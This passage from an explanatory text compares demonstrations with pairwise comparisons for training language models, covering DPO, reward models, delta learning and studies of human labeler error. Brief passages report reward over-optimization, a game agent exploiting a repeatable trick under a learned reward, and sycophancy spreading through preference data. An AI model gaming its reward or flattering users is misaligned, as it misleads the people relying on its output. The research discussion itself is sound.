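DPO has no separate reward model, but the change in each answer's log-probability plays the same role, and repeated passes through the same pairs can push it too far. Pipano and colleagues measured this in their summarisation experiment. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained model with those from the model before training, on 512 posts outside the training set:

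| Passes through the comparisons | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

DPO was slightly ahead of its starting model after one pass through the verdicts, but after three more passes through the same verdicts it was losing almost two contests in three. SquaredPO avoided this decline, although it barely improved on the starting model. The researchers used a single model and dataset, and set $\beta$ to 0.01, a weak penalty that leaves DPO plenty of room to drift.

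## What does a comparison say that a reference answer leaves out?

A reference answer usually holds far more information than a verdict, but it still leaves some things out. The employee's reply about the kettle meets all five of the shop's requirements. It doesn't show which requirement matters most, which mistake would do the most harm, or which other replies the shop would have accepted just as readily. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a request to explain gradient descent, a standard training algorithm, in two sentences. A concise reference has the right length, but it doesn't show that the length is the important part. Comparing it with an equally correct page-long answer supplies that information.

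### Which requirement matters most

Suppose the shop wants its replies to mention the 30-day limit, ask for the receipt, give the return address, offer the free label and leave out the sales pitch. There are 5! = 120 ways to rank these requirements by importance, so specifying a full ranking takes $\log_2 120$, or about 6.9 bits, which is more than the 5 bits needed to identify the target. The reference answer provides none of this ranking information, because a reply that meets every requirement would look the same under all 120 rankings.

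Comparisons between flawed drafts can supply them. If one draft omits only the address and another omits only the request for the receipt, an error-free verdict reveals which omission is worse. Six verdicts have only 64 possible outcomes, too few to separate 120 rankings, but seven are enough if the shop picks each pair in light of the earlier results:

| Verdict | Requirements that the two drafts break | More important |
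|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address, receipt | Address |
| 2 | 30-day limit, free label | 30-day limit |
| 3 | Address, 30-day limit | Address |
| 4 | 30-day limit, no sales pitch | 30-day limit |
| 5 | Free label, no sales pitch | Free label |
| 6 | Free label, receipt | Receipt |
| 7 | 30-day limit, receipt | 30-day limit |

The first three verdicts rank the address above the limit and the limit above the label. The next two rank the ban on sales pitches below all three, and the last two rank the receipt between the limit and the label.

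Comparing drafts with several faults shows something about how much each requirement matters, as well as their order of importance. If the labeler prefers a reply that gets the address right and the other four requirements wrong to one that does the reverse, the address matters more than the other four combined, provided the harm from separate faults adds up.

The SFT loss does not reflect this ranking. If a policy gives the correct digit of a postcode a 50% probability, its loss on that digit is one bit. The loss is the same when the policy is evenly split between "send" and "return", although only a wrong digit can get a kettle delivered to the wrong building.

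Stiennon and colleagues measured how well different scores predict which of two summaries people prefer. When both summaries came from policies trained on human feedback, people preferred the one that a model fine-tuned on reference summaries rated more probable no more than half the time. Reward models fitted to comparisons agreed with people 62% of the time. ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with the reference, agreed about 50% of the time. Reference answers were therefore a poor guide to quality here, both for imitation and for grading.

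The reward models also learned from the verdicts which small differences matter. When labelers made minimal edits to improve some summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it had also learned to prefer longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

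### When many answers are correct

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees one good answer to each prompt and never learns which others would have been acceptable. They measure a policy by its value $V$, the average reward of its answers. If every answer is simply right or wrong, the value is the share that are right. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ should do almost as well as the demonstrator $\tilde\pi$:

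$$V(\hat\pi)\ge V(\tilde\pi)-\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall the developer will tolerate. Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a known, finite collection $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards. They assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. The usual theory of SFT instead assumes that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited set. For mathematics, the usual assumption requires a model of how particular students write their solutions, while the assumption about rewards requires only a model of what makes a solution correct. If the demonstrator is always correct, the assumption about rewards is provably weaker.

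SFT is a form of *maximum likelihood* estimation, which picks the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail in two ways. In the first, the standard for the shop's replies could be either strict, accepting only reply A to each question, or lenient, accepting A or B. The strict standard is the true one, so every demonstration is an A. Both standards fit the data, and a policy that answers A to every question in the training set and B to every new one has the highest possible likelihood. The theorem shows only that some of the policies that maximize likelihood are bad. A real network trained only on A would probably keep answering A.

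The second failure doesn't depend on a tie. Suppose the learner can only use policies that choose evenly among all the replies that one of the standards accepts. The true standard accepts 101 replies and a false one accepts 100, and the only reply they share is the one the employee always writes. That reply has probability 1/100 under the false standard and 1/101 under the true one, so maximum likelihood selects the false standard. The resulting policy is wrong 99% of the time, however many copies of the employee's reply it trains on. A single error-free comparison between a reply that only the true standard accepts and one that only the false standard accepts would have identified the true standard. The first case would take more than one verdict, because the lenient standard rates A and B equally and so also allows a verdict for A.

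Both failures arise because maximum likelihood training fits a policy to how often the demonstrator gives each answer, which is harder than learning to answer well. Suppose every answer to every prompt were correct. Any policy would then be perfect without training, but with infinitely many prompts, no finite number of demonstrations would be enough to copy one demonstrator's choices.

The learner that Joshi and colleagues propose keeps a weight $w(r)$ for each candidate reward, starting at 1. When rewards are right-or-wrong and the demonstrator is always correct, it answers each prompt with the reply $\hat y$ that has the most total weight behind it, then sees the demonstration $y$ and updates:

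$$w(r)\leftarrow\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } r \text{ rejects } y\\ 2\,w(r) & \text{if } r \text{ accepts } y \text{ and rejects } \hat y\\ w(r) & \text{if } r \text{ accepts both}\end{cases}$$

Nobody tells the learner whether its own reply was correct. The doubling protects it anyway. Because $\hat y$ had the most support, the weight added by doubling can't exceed the weight removed, so the total never rises above its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$, the number of candidates. Every mistake doubles the weight of the true reward. After $M$ mistakes that weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed the total, so

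$$M\le\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$$

In the kettle example, each of the five features could be required, forbidden or optional. That makes $3^5=243$ possible standards, so the learner makes at most seven mistakes, however many questions customers ask.

With a fixed set of $m$ demonstrations from a perfect demonstrator, a version of this learner has an error rate of at most a constant times $\log|\mathcal{R}|/m$, plus a small term for unlucky samples. The number of possible answers doesn't appear in the bound. With an imperfect demonstrator, the error may shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the faster rate returns if the learner may submit two or more answers and is scored on the best one.

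Nobody can yet train a language model this way. A direct implementation needs a separate weight for every candidate reward, and a reward model with 8 billion 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{256\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. Even with unlimited computing power, the guarantee for such a collection would be too weak to be useful until the dataset held trillions of demonstrations. The learner is also designed only to match the demonstrator, not to identify the true reward, so it may never learn that the free label was optional.

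A comparison can test whether a label matters by pairing a reply with the same reply minus the label. A single forced choice can't show indifference, because a labeler who doesn't care about the label will still have to pick one reply. Indifference shows up only as an even split over many verdicts, or as a tie if the form allows one. Anyone who trains a reward model on forced choices should therefore check how it scores equally good answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes prompts with several valid answers. A reward model does well on these prompts if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, with a wider gap between the two groups than among the correct answers. If the scores of correct answers differ too much, reinforcement learning may push the policy more strongly towards the phrasing the reward model scores highest than towards being correct.

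### Going beyond the examples

A ranking of imperfect attempts can take a model further than perfect imitation, which only makes it as good as the person it imitates, because the ranking shows what changes as the attempts improve. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* with a method called T-REX. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded a program playing 12 times at different stages of its training and ranked the recordings by score. They hid the on-screen score and used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to pairs of clips. A new program then practised for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward.

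The program trained on ranked recordings beat the best recording in seven of the eight games and more than doubled the best score in four. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best recording. A program that imitated the same recordings did worse than their average in every game. Brown and colleagues explain part of the advantage by pointing out that demonstrations alone can't rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, since any behavior is optimal under it. A single ranked pair rules it out, because one recording must earn more reward than the other.

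The learned rewards didn't always match the true score. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best recording scored 13,235. In Q\*bert, it scored 32,346 and the best recording scored 800, but the learned reward tracked the true score poorly there, and the program had happened to find a trick it could repeat, luring an enemy off the edge. The published scores are the best of three runs. When paid workers watched the recordings and ranked them, they ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. With their rankings, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

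A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), removed the need for anyone to rank demonstrations. It trains a policy by imitation, then adds more and more noise to the policy's actions. More noise makes the behaviour worse, so the examples can be ranked by noise level.

For language models, the early evidence came from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The reference answers were summaries written by the people who posted them. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons and measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the reference. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained with supervised fine-tuning. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the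 rate was about 65% even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries. Its summaries received the top overall grade 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the references.

These references were fairly easy to beat, since forum users wrote them without following the researchers' definition of a good summary. On a separate collection of news articles, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary supplied with it. The researchers hired and coached labelers for thousands of hours to make the comparisons, but couldn't afford an equivalent set of carefully written demonstrations. The result therefore shows that comparisons can take a model past the references it started from, but not whether the same effort spent on better references would have done as well. Over-optimization also limited the gains. Past a certain point, people liked summaries less as their scores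 from an earlier reward model rose.

### Two weak answers and the difference between them

In the Reddit study, the models started out about as good as the references or slightly worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested a harder case, in which neither answer in a pair is better than what the model can already write. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. They removed strong models' answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5.

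A second experiment shows the mechanism more plainly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO that preferred answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. The three-over-two pairs showed that more headings were better, but not how many to use. The three-heading references did provide a target number, but it was lower than the model's starting average.

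Geng and colleagues then built a full training set without any judge. A small model wrote all the winners, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote all the losers. With these pairs they trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and measured its average over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the winners | Trained model's average |
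|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, with much stronger writers and GPT-4o as judge | – | 63.0 |

The labels in these pairs record only which model wrote which answer. As in the judge-free experiment by Won and colleagues, the information comes from the choice of texts. Here, the pairs are chosen on the basis that the larger model usually writes better answers, and GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them.

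For a simple classifier, Geng and colleagues prove that two bad teachers can improve a better student. Let vectors of length one represent the perfect classifier $\theta^*$, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$. A teacher's accuracy rises with its inner product with $\theta^*$, written $\alpha_c$ for the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ for the worse. Training the student to side with the first teacher against the second moves it, on average, along $\theta_c-\theta_r$, and

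$$\langle\theta_c-\theta_r,\;\theta^*\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r>0$$

The step therefore has a component in the right direction even if both teachers are poor, but it also contains the teachers' errors. When the vectors have many dimensions, those errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's, so moderate training helps. Too much training also fits the teachers' errors.

### How much the winner's quality matters

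Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same base model in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They collected five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to sort them into "best", "high", "medium", "low" and "worst", and varied one side of the pair at a time. The base model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length. Training on pairs of "best" and "worst" answers from the larger of their two prompt collections raised the score to 36.5. Replacing the "worst" answers with "high" ones lowered it only to 33.6, whereas replacing the "best" answers with "low" ones lowered it to 25.8.

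A better winner also widens the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Improving the winners while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.4 for widening the gap with identical winners. They conclude that DPO works mainly by teaching the model what the winners are like, and that the winners' quality limits how well the model can perform.

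Their own theory suggests when this should hold. If developers draw winners and losers independently from two distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the shop's model gives the right address in 90% of its replies, while 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers contain it. SFT on the winners would pull the model down towards 60%. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the model's odds of a right address, 9 to 1, by 2.25, which raises its rate to 95%. But if the losers come from the model itself, 90% of them contain the right address, and the formula gives exactly the winners' 60%, the same as SFT. The same formula therefore produces delta learning in the first case and a model no better than the winners in the second. With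 $\beta=0.1$, the odds in the first case would grow more than 3,000-fold, which resembles what happened to the headings.

Pan and colleagues tested the second case. They compared SFT on the best answers with a form of DPO that takes its losers from the current model, and the AlpacaEval scores were close, at 35.8 and 37.6. SFT on the best answers greatly improved results on this benchmark, so the model could learn by imitating them, whereas SFT on the weak winners in Geng and colleagues' experiments did harm.

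The findings about the gap are compatible too. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved as the gap widened, up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly beyond that point, where a wider gap adds little, although the two studies measured quality on different scales. Even with a gap, training made the base model worse when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the winners and the 32- or 14-billion one wrote the losers. Both the winning and losing answers became less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behaviour in the strong losers.

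The studies do conflict on the claim about a ceiling. In Geng and colleagues' study, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but the model trained to prefer its answers to the 1.5B model's scored 36.1. Pan and colleagues got about the same score, 36.5, from their best winners, though Geng and colleagues used over six times as many prompts. Evidently, weak winners don't cap the trained model's score when the losers are even weaker.

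The studies also disagree about winners that are stronger than the base model. Geng and colleagues found that improving the winners beyond the base model's level brought little extra benefit. Their method should have favoured the strong writers, because they kept the best result for each writer and the larger models had more possible partners. Pan and colleagues still saw clear gains from better winners with the gap held steady. The choice of tests may partly explain the disagreement. In Pan and colleagues' main experiment, going from low-quality winners to the best ones added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on school mathematics and 3.4 on a broad test of knowledge, and Geng and colleagues averaged over many tests like the latter two.

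Later work supports delta learning and helps identify which differences matter. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the Olmo model's scores on every task evaluated, while DPO that preferred those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's strongly improved its scores in mathematics and code. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) finds that the correctness of the final answers doesn't explain the benefit on reasoning tasks. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality, such as how coherently one step follows from another, worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

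Two models also differ in ways unrelated to quality, and DPO trains on those differences too. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that training on pairs from a single combination of models consistently gives worse results than training on pairs from several. Using more models to write the responses, still without a judge, recovers part of the lost performance for most of the models tested. The unwanted differences can include a tendency to agree with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this tendency can spread through pairs on neutral subjects.

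## How do human mistakes change which signal is more informative?

The count in bits allowed for labelers who pick the wrong draft a quarter of the time, but it assumed that the employee's reply about the kettle was perfect. Employees sometimes forget the free label, copy an old address or write something too vague to be useful, and SFT trains the model on whatever they wrote. Whether a reference answer still carries more information than a comparison depends on how often people make each kind of mistake and whether the mistakes cancel out.

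### One model for both kinds of mistake

Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed in 2020 that many forms of human feedback are really the same act: a person picks one option from a set and is more likely to pick a better one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use this idea to compare demonstrations with comparisons. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ the reward of option $c$, the person picks $c$ with probability

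$$\Pr(c\mid C)=\frac{e^{\kappa\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\kappa\,r(c')}}$$

where $\kappa$ is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows they almost always choose the best option. In a comparison, $C$ contains two drafts, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with the reward gap multiplied by $\kappa$. In a demonstration, $C$ contains everything the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among whole behaviours. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a series of choices, one action at a time, because in their tasks chance can intervene between actions. Chance doesn't intervene while someone writes a reply, so the simpler version is enough here.

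A demonstration can carry many bits because a reliable person who finds the right reply among thousands has ruled out all the others. But a large set of options also gives an unreliable person more ways to go wrong. Suppose one good reply scores three points higher than each of 1,000 poor ones, and $\kappa$ is 1. A labeler who compares the good reply with one poor reply picks the good one 95% of the time, while a writer with the same $\kappa$ who has to find it among all 1,001 replies produces it only 2% of the time.

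### When comparisons carry more information

Ghosal and colleagues tested this in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Each square had one of four colours, and the reward for a path depended on the colours it crossed. A simulated person knew what each colour was worth, and the learner had to work out these values from demonstrated paths or from comparisons between two paths. For each value of $\kappa$, the researchers calculated how much the best available question of each type would reduce the learner's uncertainty.

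Demonstrations carried more information than comparisons when the person was reliable, but less when the person was unreliable, even though both signals had the same coefficient. The researchers had expected demonstrations to carry more information in both cases, since a demonstration is a choice among all paths.

The researchers explain the result with a small constructed example. The person cares about one of $N$ issues, and the learner doesn't know which issue it is or which side the person takes. Each issue has two extreme options, one for each side, and many cautious options that bring a smaller reward if they match the person's view and a smaller penalty if they don't. An unreliable demonstrator often lands on a cautious option because there are so many of them, and a cautious option reveals little. A comparison can leave out the cautious options and offer just the two extremes, but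 it may ask about the wrong issue, which happens more often as $N$ grows. With a single issue, comparisons are always more informative. With several, these effects can balance, and in the case the researchers plotted, demonstrations become more informative than comparisons once the coefficient exceeds about 1.

The same switch appears in a version of the kettle example small enough to calculate. Suppose the shop may or may not want the free label, and may or may not want the sales pitch, and the model doesn't know either preference. There are four equally likely targets, so the model has 2 bits to learn. The employee can write one of four specific replies, one for each combination, or any of 20 vague ones such as "Thanks for your message, we'll look into it". A specific reply earns a point for each feature that matches the shop's wishes. A vague reply earns one point whatever the shop wants,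 so it reveals nothing about those wishes.

The employee writes a specific reply with probability

$$q=\frac{(1+e^{\kappa})^2}{(1+e^{\kappa})^2+20\,e^{\kappa}}$$

Each feature in a specific reply is right with probability $\sigma(\kappa)$, which is also the probability that a labeler chooses correctly between two drafts that differ in one feature. If such a comparison carries $I$ bits, the demonstration therefore carries $2qI$ bits and is more informative than the comparison when $q$ is above one half.

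| Coefficient $\kappa$ | Chance of getting a feature right | Chance that the reply is specific | Bits from a comparison | Bits from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 88% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 53% | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 88% | 0.94 | 1.66 |

The switch comes at about 2.9, but that number depends on the set-up. If the model has to learn all five kettle features, and a vague reply is again worth half the maximum score, a demonstration is more informative than a one-feature comparison at every level of reliability. Comparisons between pairs that differ in several features can still be more informative than a demonstration when choices are close to random. The more details a reference answer contains, the less reliable its writer has to be before a comparison becomes more informative.

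The switch can also come later than in the table, because people may be better at comparing than at writing. For example, if an employee writes with a coefficient of 3 and compares with a coefficient of 5, a reply provides 0.76 bits and a verdict provides 0.94 bits.

However, the gridworld result overstates how informative developers' typical comparisons are. Ghosal and colleagues measured the most informative pair of paths, whereas developers usually use whatever drafts the model writes, and those pairs rarely differ in only one feature.

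### Trusting people too much

A learner has to assume a value of $\kappa$ to interpret people's choices. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work usually set it to 1 or to another fixed value for every type of feedback. They found that overestimating $\kappa$ does much more harm than underestimating it.

If a person picks an option worth $d$ points less than the best one, a learner that assumes a coefficient of $\hat\kappa$ gives that choice a probability of at most $e^{-\hat\kappa d}$ under the true reward. An overconfident learner therefore treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward. For example, when a labeler with a coefficient of 1 compares kettle drafts one point apart, each verdict should multiply the odds in favour of the winning feature by $e$, or about 2.7. A learner that assumes a coefficient of 5 multiplies them by 148. The majority of three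 verdicts is wrong 18% of the time, usually by two to one. After a two-to-one error, a learner that assumes the correct coefficient favours the wrong answer by 2.7 to 1 and can easily recover, while the overconfident learner favours it by 148 to 1.

Underestimating the person's reliability mostly makes the learner cautious. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever coefficient the learner assumes. In the simulations, underestimating reliability made the estimated value of each colour less accurate but barely affected the quality of the paths the learner then chose.

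A developer can measure reliability first instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues gave the simulated person four known rewards, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and fitted the coefficient to the results. Learning with the fitted value worked about as well as learning with the true one. A shop could do the same by mixing in pairs of drafts where it already knows which is better.

The coefficient also affects which question the learner should ask. In one simulation, demonstrations had a coefficient of 0.1 and comparisons a coefficient of 10. A learner that assumed 1 for both chose its questions badly, and using the correct coefficients to choose them made a large difference. When the assumed value was too high for every type of feedback and demonstrations were the most reliable, correcting how the learner interpreted the answers mattered more than correcting how it chose the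 questions.

Seven people then took part in a user study on the same kind of grid. For each of five sets of colour values, the researchers told them what each colour was worth and asked for five demonstrations and five comparisons. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep moving if the participant didn't press a key in time. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour. Fitting the coefficient improved learning from demonstrations, and it helped most when the learner could choose between the two types of question. It made no significant difference for comparisons, where people were already close to perfect.

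The study supports measuring reliability separately for each type of feedback. It is weak evidence that people are generally better at comparing than demonstrating, because the interface largely determined that result. Participants also knew the exact reward, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted, which is often the hard part of judging a reply.

### One demonstration and fifteen comparisons

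If the two signals fail in different ways, a developer may do better with both. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. In their tasks, a robot has to learn the weights in a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars. After each answer, the robot picks the pair of movements likely to be most informative, accounting for how hard the pair will be for a person to judge.

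On four simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues gave the robot one demonstration followed by 15 comparisons, 15 comparisons followed by one demonstration, or 15 comparisons alone. They ran each version 100 times with different true weights and measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones. The match was worst without the demonstration, especially after few comparisons. The order mattered much less, but putting the demonstration first was consistently better.

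The advantage of that order follows from how information adds up. Let $\omega$ be the weights, $D$ the demonstration and $a$ the answer to a comparison. Together they provide

$$I(\omega;\,D)+I(\omega;\,a\mid D)$$

The first term is the same whenever the demonstration arrives. The second is at least as large when the robot chooses its question after seeing the demonstration as when it chooses before, because it can then ask about what the demonstration left uncertain. Bıyık and colleagues extend this argument to a series of questions. However, their robot picks each question without planning ahead, which may not produce the best series, so for 15 questions the simulations are better evidence than the proof.

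These demonstrations contained no human error. The researchers searched 500,000 precomputed options and used the movement that scored highest under the simulated person's reward. In an earlier experiment, they used a less exact method to compute the demonstrations and varied how many they gave. One demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. In these tasks, one demonstration therefore replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. But three demonstrations did worse than one with the robot arm, where good movements are hard to produce. The extra low-quality demonstrations increased the robot's confidence in the wrong weights, and the comparisons then had to correct that error.

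Bıyık and colleagues also had 15 people train a physical robot arm, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, each of which took about 45 seconds to generate. Many struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. As a group, they rated the robot trained on both signals as significantly better at the task and preferred it overall, but did not find it significantly easier to use.

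Ghosal and colleagues caution against making "demonstrations first" a general rule. The two studies are compatible because the argument for collecting demonstrations first applies when the developer will collect both signals anyway. It doesn't show that a demonstration is worth collecting from someone who demonstrates almost at random.

### Do people compare better than they score?

Larger studies of human error have used crowd workers, but they test comparisons against numerical scores, not written answers. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers per task. On average, half the workers on each task entered numbers, such as a person's age from a photograph. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons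 by checking which of two consecutive items the worker had scored higher.

A score between 0 and 100 can hold up to 6.7 bits and a comparison only one. It is tempting to conclude from the data processing inequality that scores can't do worse, since anyone can turn scores into comparisons afterwards. But the inequality applies to calculations on the same data, and a person who answers a different question produces different data. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, reported these revised results:

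| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
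| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. Comparing took less time than scoring in every task and produced fewer errors in six of the seven. The exception was rating taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot's replies, where scoring produced slightly fewer errors. In the 2014 version, comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks, sometimes by a much larger margin. For distances between cities, the error rate for scores was 46% in that version and 20% in the later one.

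Fewer errors per answer don't settle which method gives better estimates, because each comparison also holds less. To study this, Shah and colleagues assume that a score equals the item's true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that a comparison depends on the true difference plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. With $n$ judgments spread evenly over $d$ items, the average squared error of the best method in the worst case is

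$$\text{scores: }\;\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{comparisons: between }\;b_1\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}\;\text{ and }\;b_2\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

The factors $b_1$ and $b_2$ depend on the noise and the range of qualities, but not on the number of items or judgments. Comparisons are certain to give the smaller error if $b_2\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scores are certain to give it if $b_1\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$. Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgments are added, so a developer can measure the noise in each method with a small pilot on items with known answers and expect the same method to be more accurate in a project of any size.

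The formulas don't locate the threshold, though. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and $\sigma_o$ is 1, the constants in the 2014 paper give a $b_2$ of about 10,000 and a $b_1$ of about 0.00002. Almost any realistic amount of noise falls between these values, where neither guarantee applies.

Using the crowd data, Shah and colleagues repeatedly combined the answers of five workers and checked the resulting estimates against the truth. Comparisons gave clearly more accurate estimates than scores for distances between cities, and somewhat more accurate ones for musical pitch. Scores were very slightly more accurate for spelling mistakes, where the two methods had similar error rates. Comparisons put the items in a better order in all three tasks.

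### What a badly calibrated score still reveals

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that scores can provide usable information beyond their order, even when nobody knows how each person uses the scale. This answers a common objection to scores, which is that a lenient person's 6 may be a strict person's 3, so only the order of each person's scores can be trusted.

In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, and chance decides who gets which. The order of each reviewer's scores says nothing here, because each gave only one. A method that uses only rankings must guess and is right half the time. Wang and Shah allow each reviewer any scale at all, even one that an adversary has chosen, as long as that reviewer gives better items higher scores. Their method picks the item with the higher score with probability

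$$\frac{1+w(g)}{2}$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two scores and $w$ is any function that rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1. This method is right more than half the time, whatever scales the reviewers use.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give a good draft 9 and a bad one 8, and a strict reviewer would give them 4 and 3. If the lenient reviewer gets the good draft, the scores are 9 and 3, so the order is right and the gap is 6. If the lenient reviewer gets the bad draft, the scores are 8 and 4, so the order is wrong and the gap is 4. The gap is always smaller when the order is wrong, because each reviewer's preference for the better draft widens the gap in the first case and narrows it in the second. A method that gives more weight to larger gaps can therefore do better than chance on average. For example, if the two assignments are equally likely and the method picks the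 higher-scored draft with probability $(1+w(g))/2$, where $g$ is the gap and $w(g)=g/(1+g)$, it is right 51.4% of the time.

The result refutes the claim that uncalibrated scores contain only an order, but the gain can be tiny. It also concerns a case in which nobody sees both items, and a single person who read both drafts would usually do far better than 51.4%. Wang and Shah had peer review in mind and exclude quick crowd tasks, where a worker's scores may not even agree with their own rankings. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), which combines ratings with comparisons, describes Wang and Shah as the only known researchers who argue for ratings, while most published findings favour comparisons. It still recommends keeping ratings, because developers have so many more of them.

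### Mistakes that don't cancel out

All these results are less reassuring when people's mistakes point in the same direction, because collecting more data cancels out random errors but not a shared bias. Suppose the shop wants no sales pitch, and leaving it out is worth one point. A labeler who errs at random, with a coefficient of 1, picks the right draft 73% of the time, and the majority of 1,000 verdicts is almost certainly right. Another labeler has the same coefficient but unconsciously adds a twentieth of a point for every extra word. If the pitch is 40 words long, the draft that includes it seems one point better to this labeler and wins 73% of the time. After 1,000 of these verdicts, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the shop wanting the pitch.

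This labeler's verdicts could equally have come from an accurate labeler whose shop likes sales pitches. The same problem would arise with a labeler who mistakes a confident tone for accuracy, or who favours replies that agree with their own opinion.

The preference for longer text in the judgments Stiennon and colleagues collected may be partly a bias of this kind. Some of it may also come from the edits themselves, since removing a sentence can remove information.

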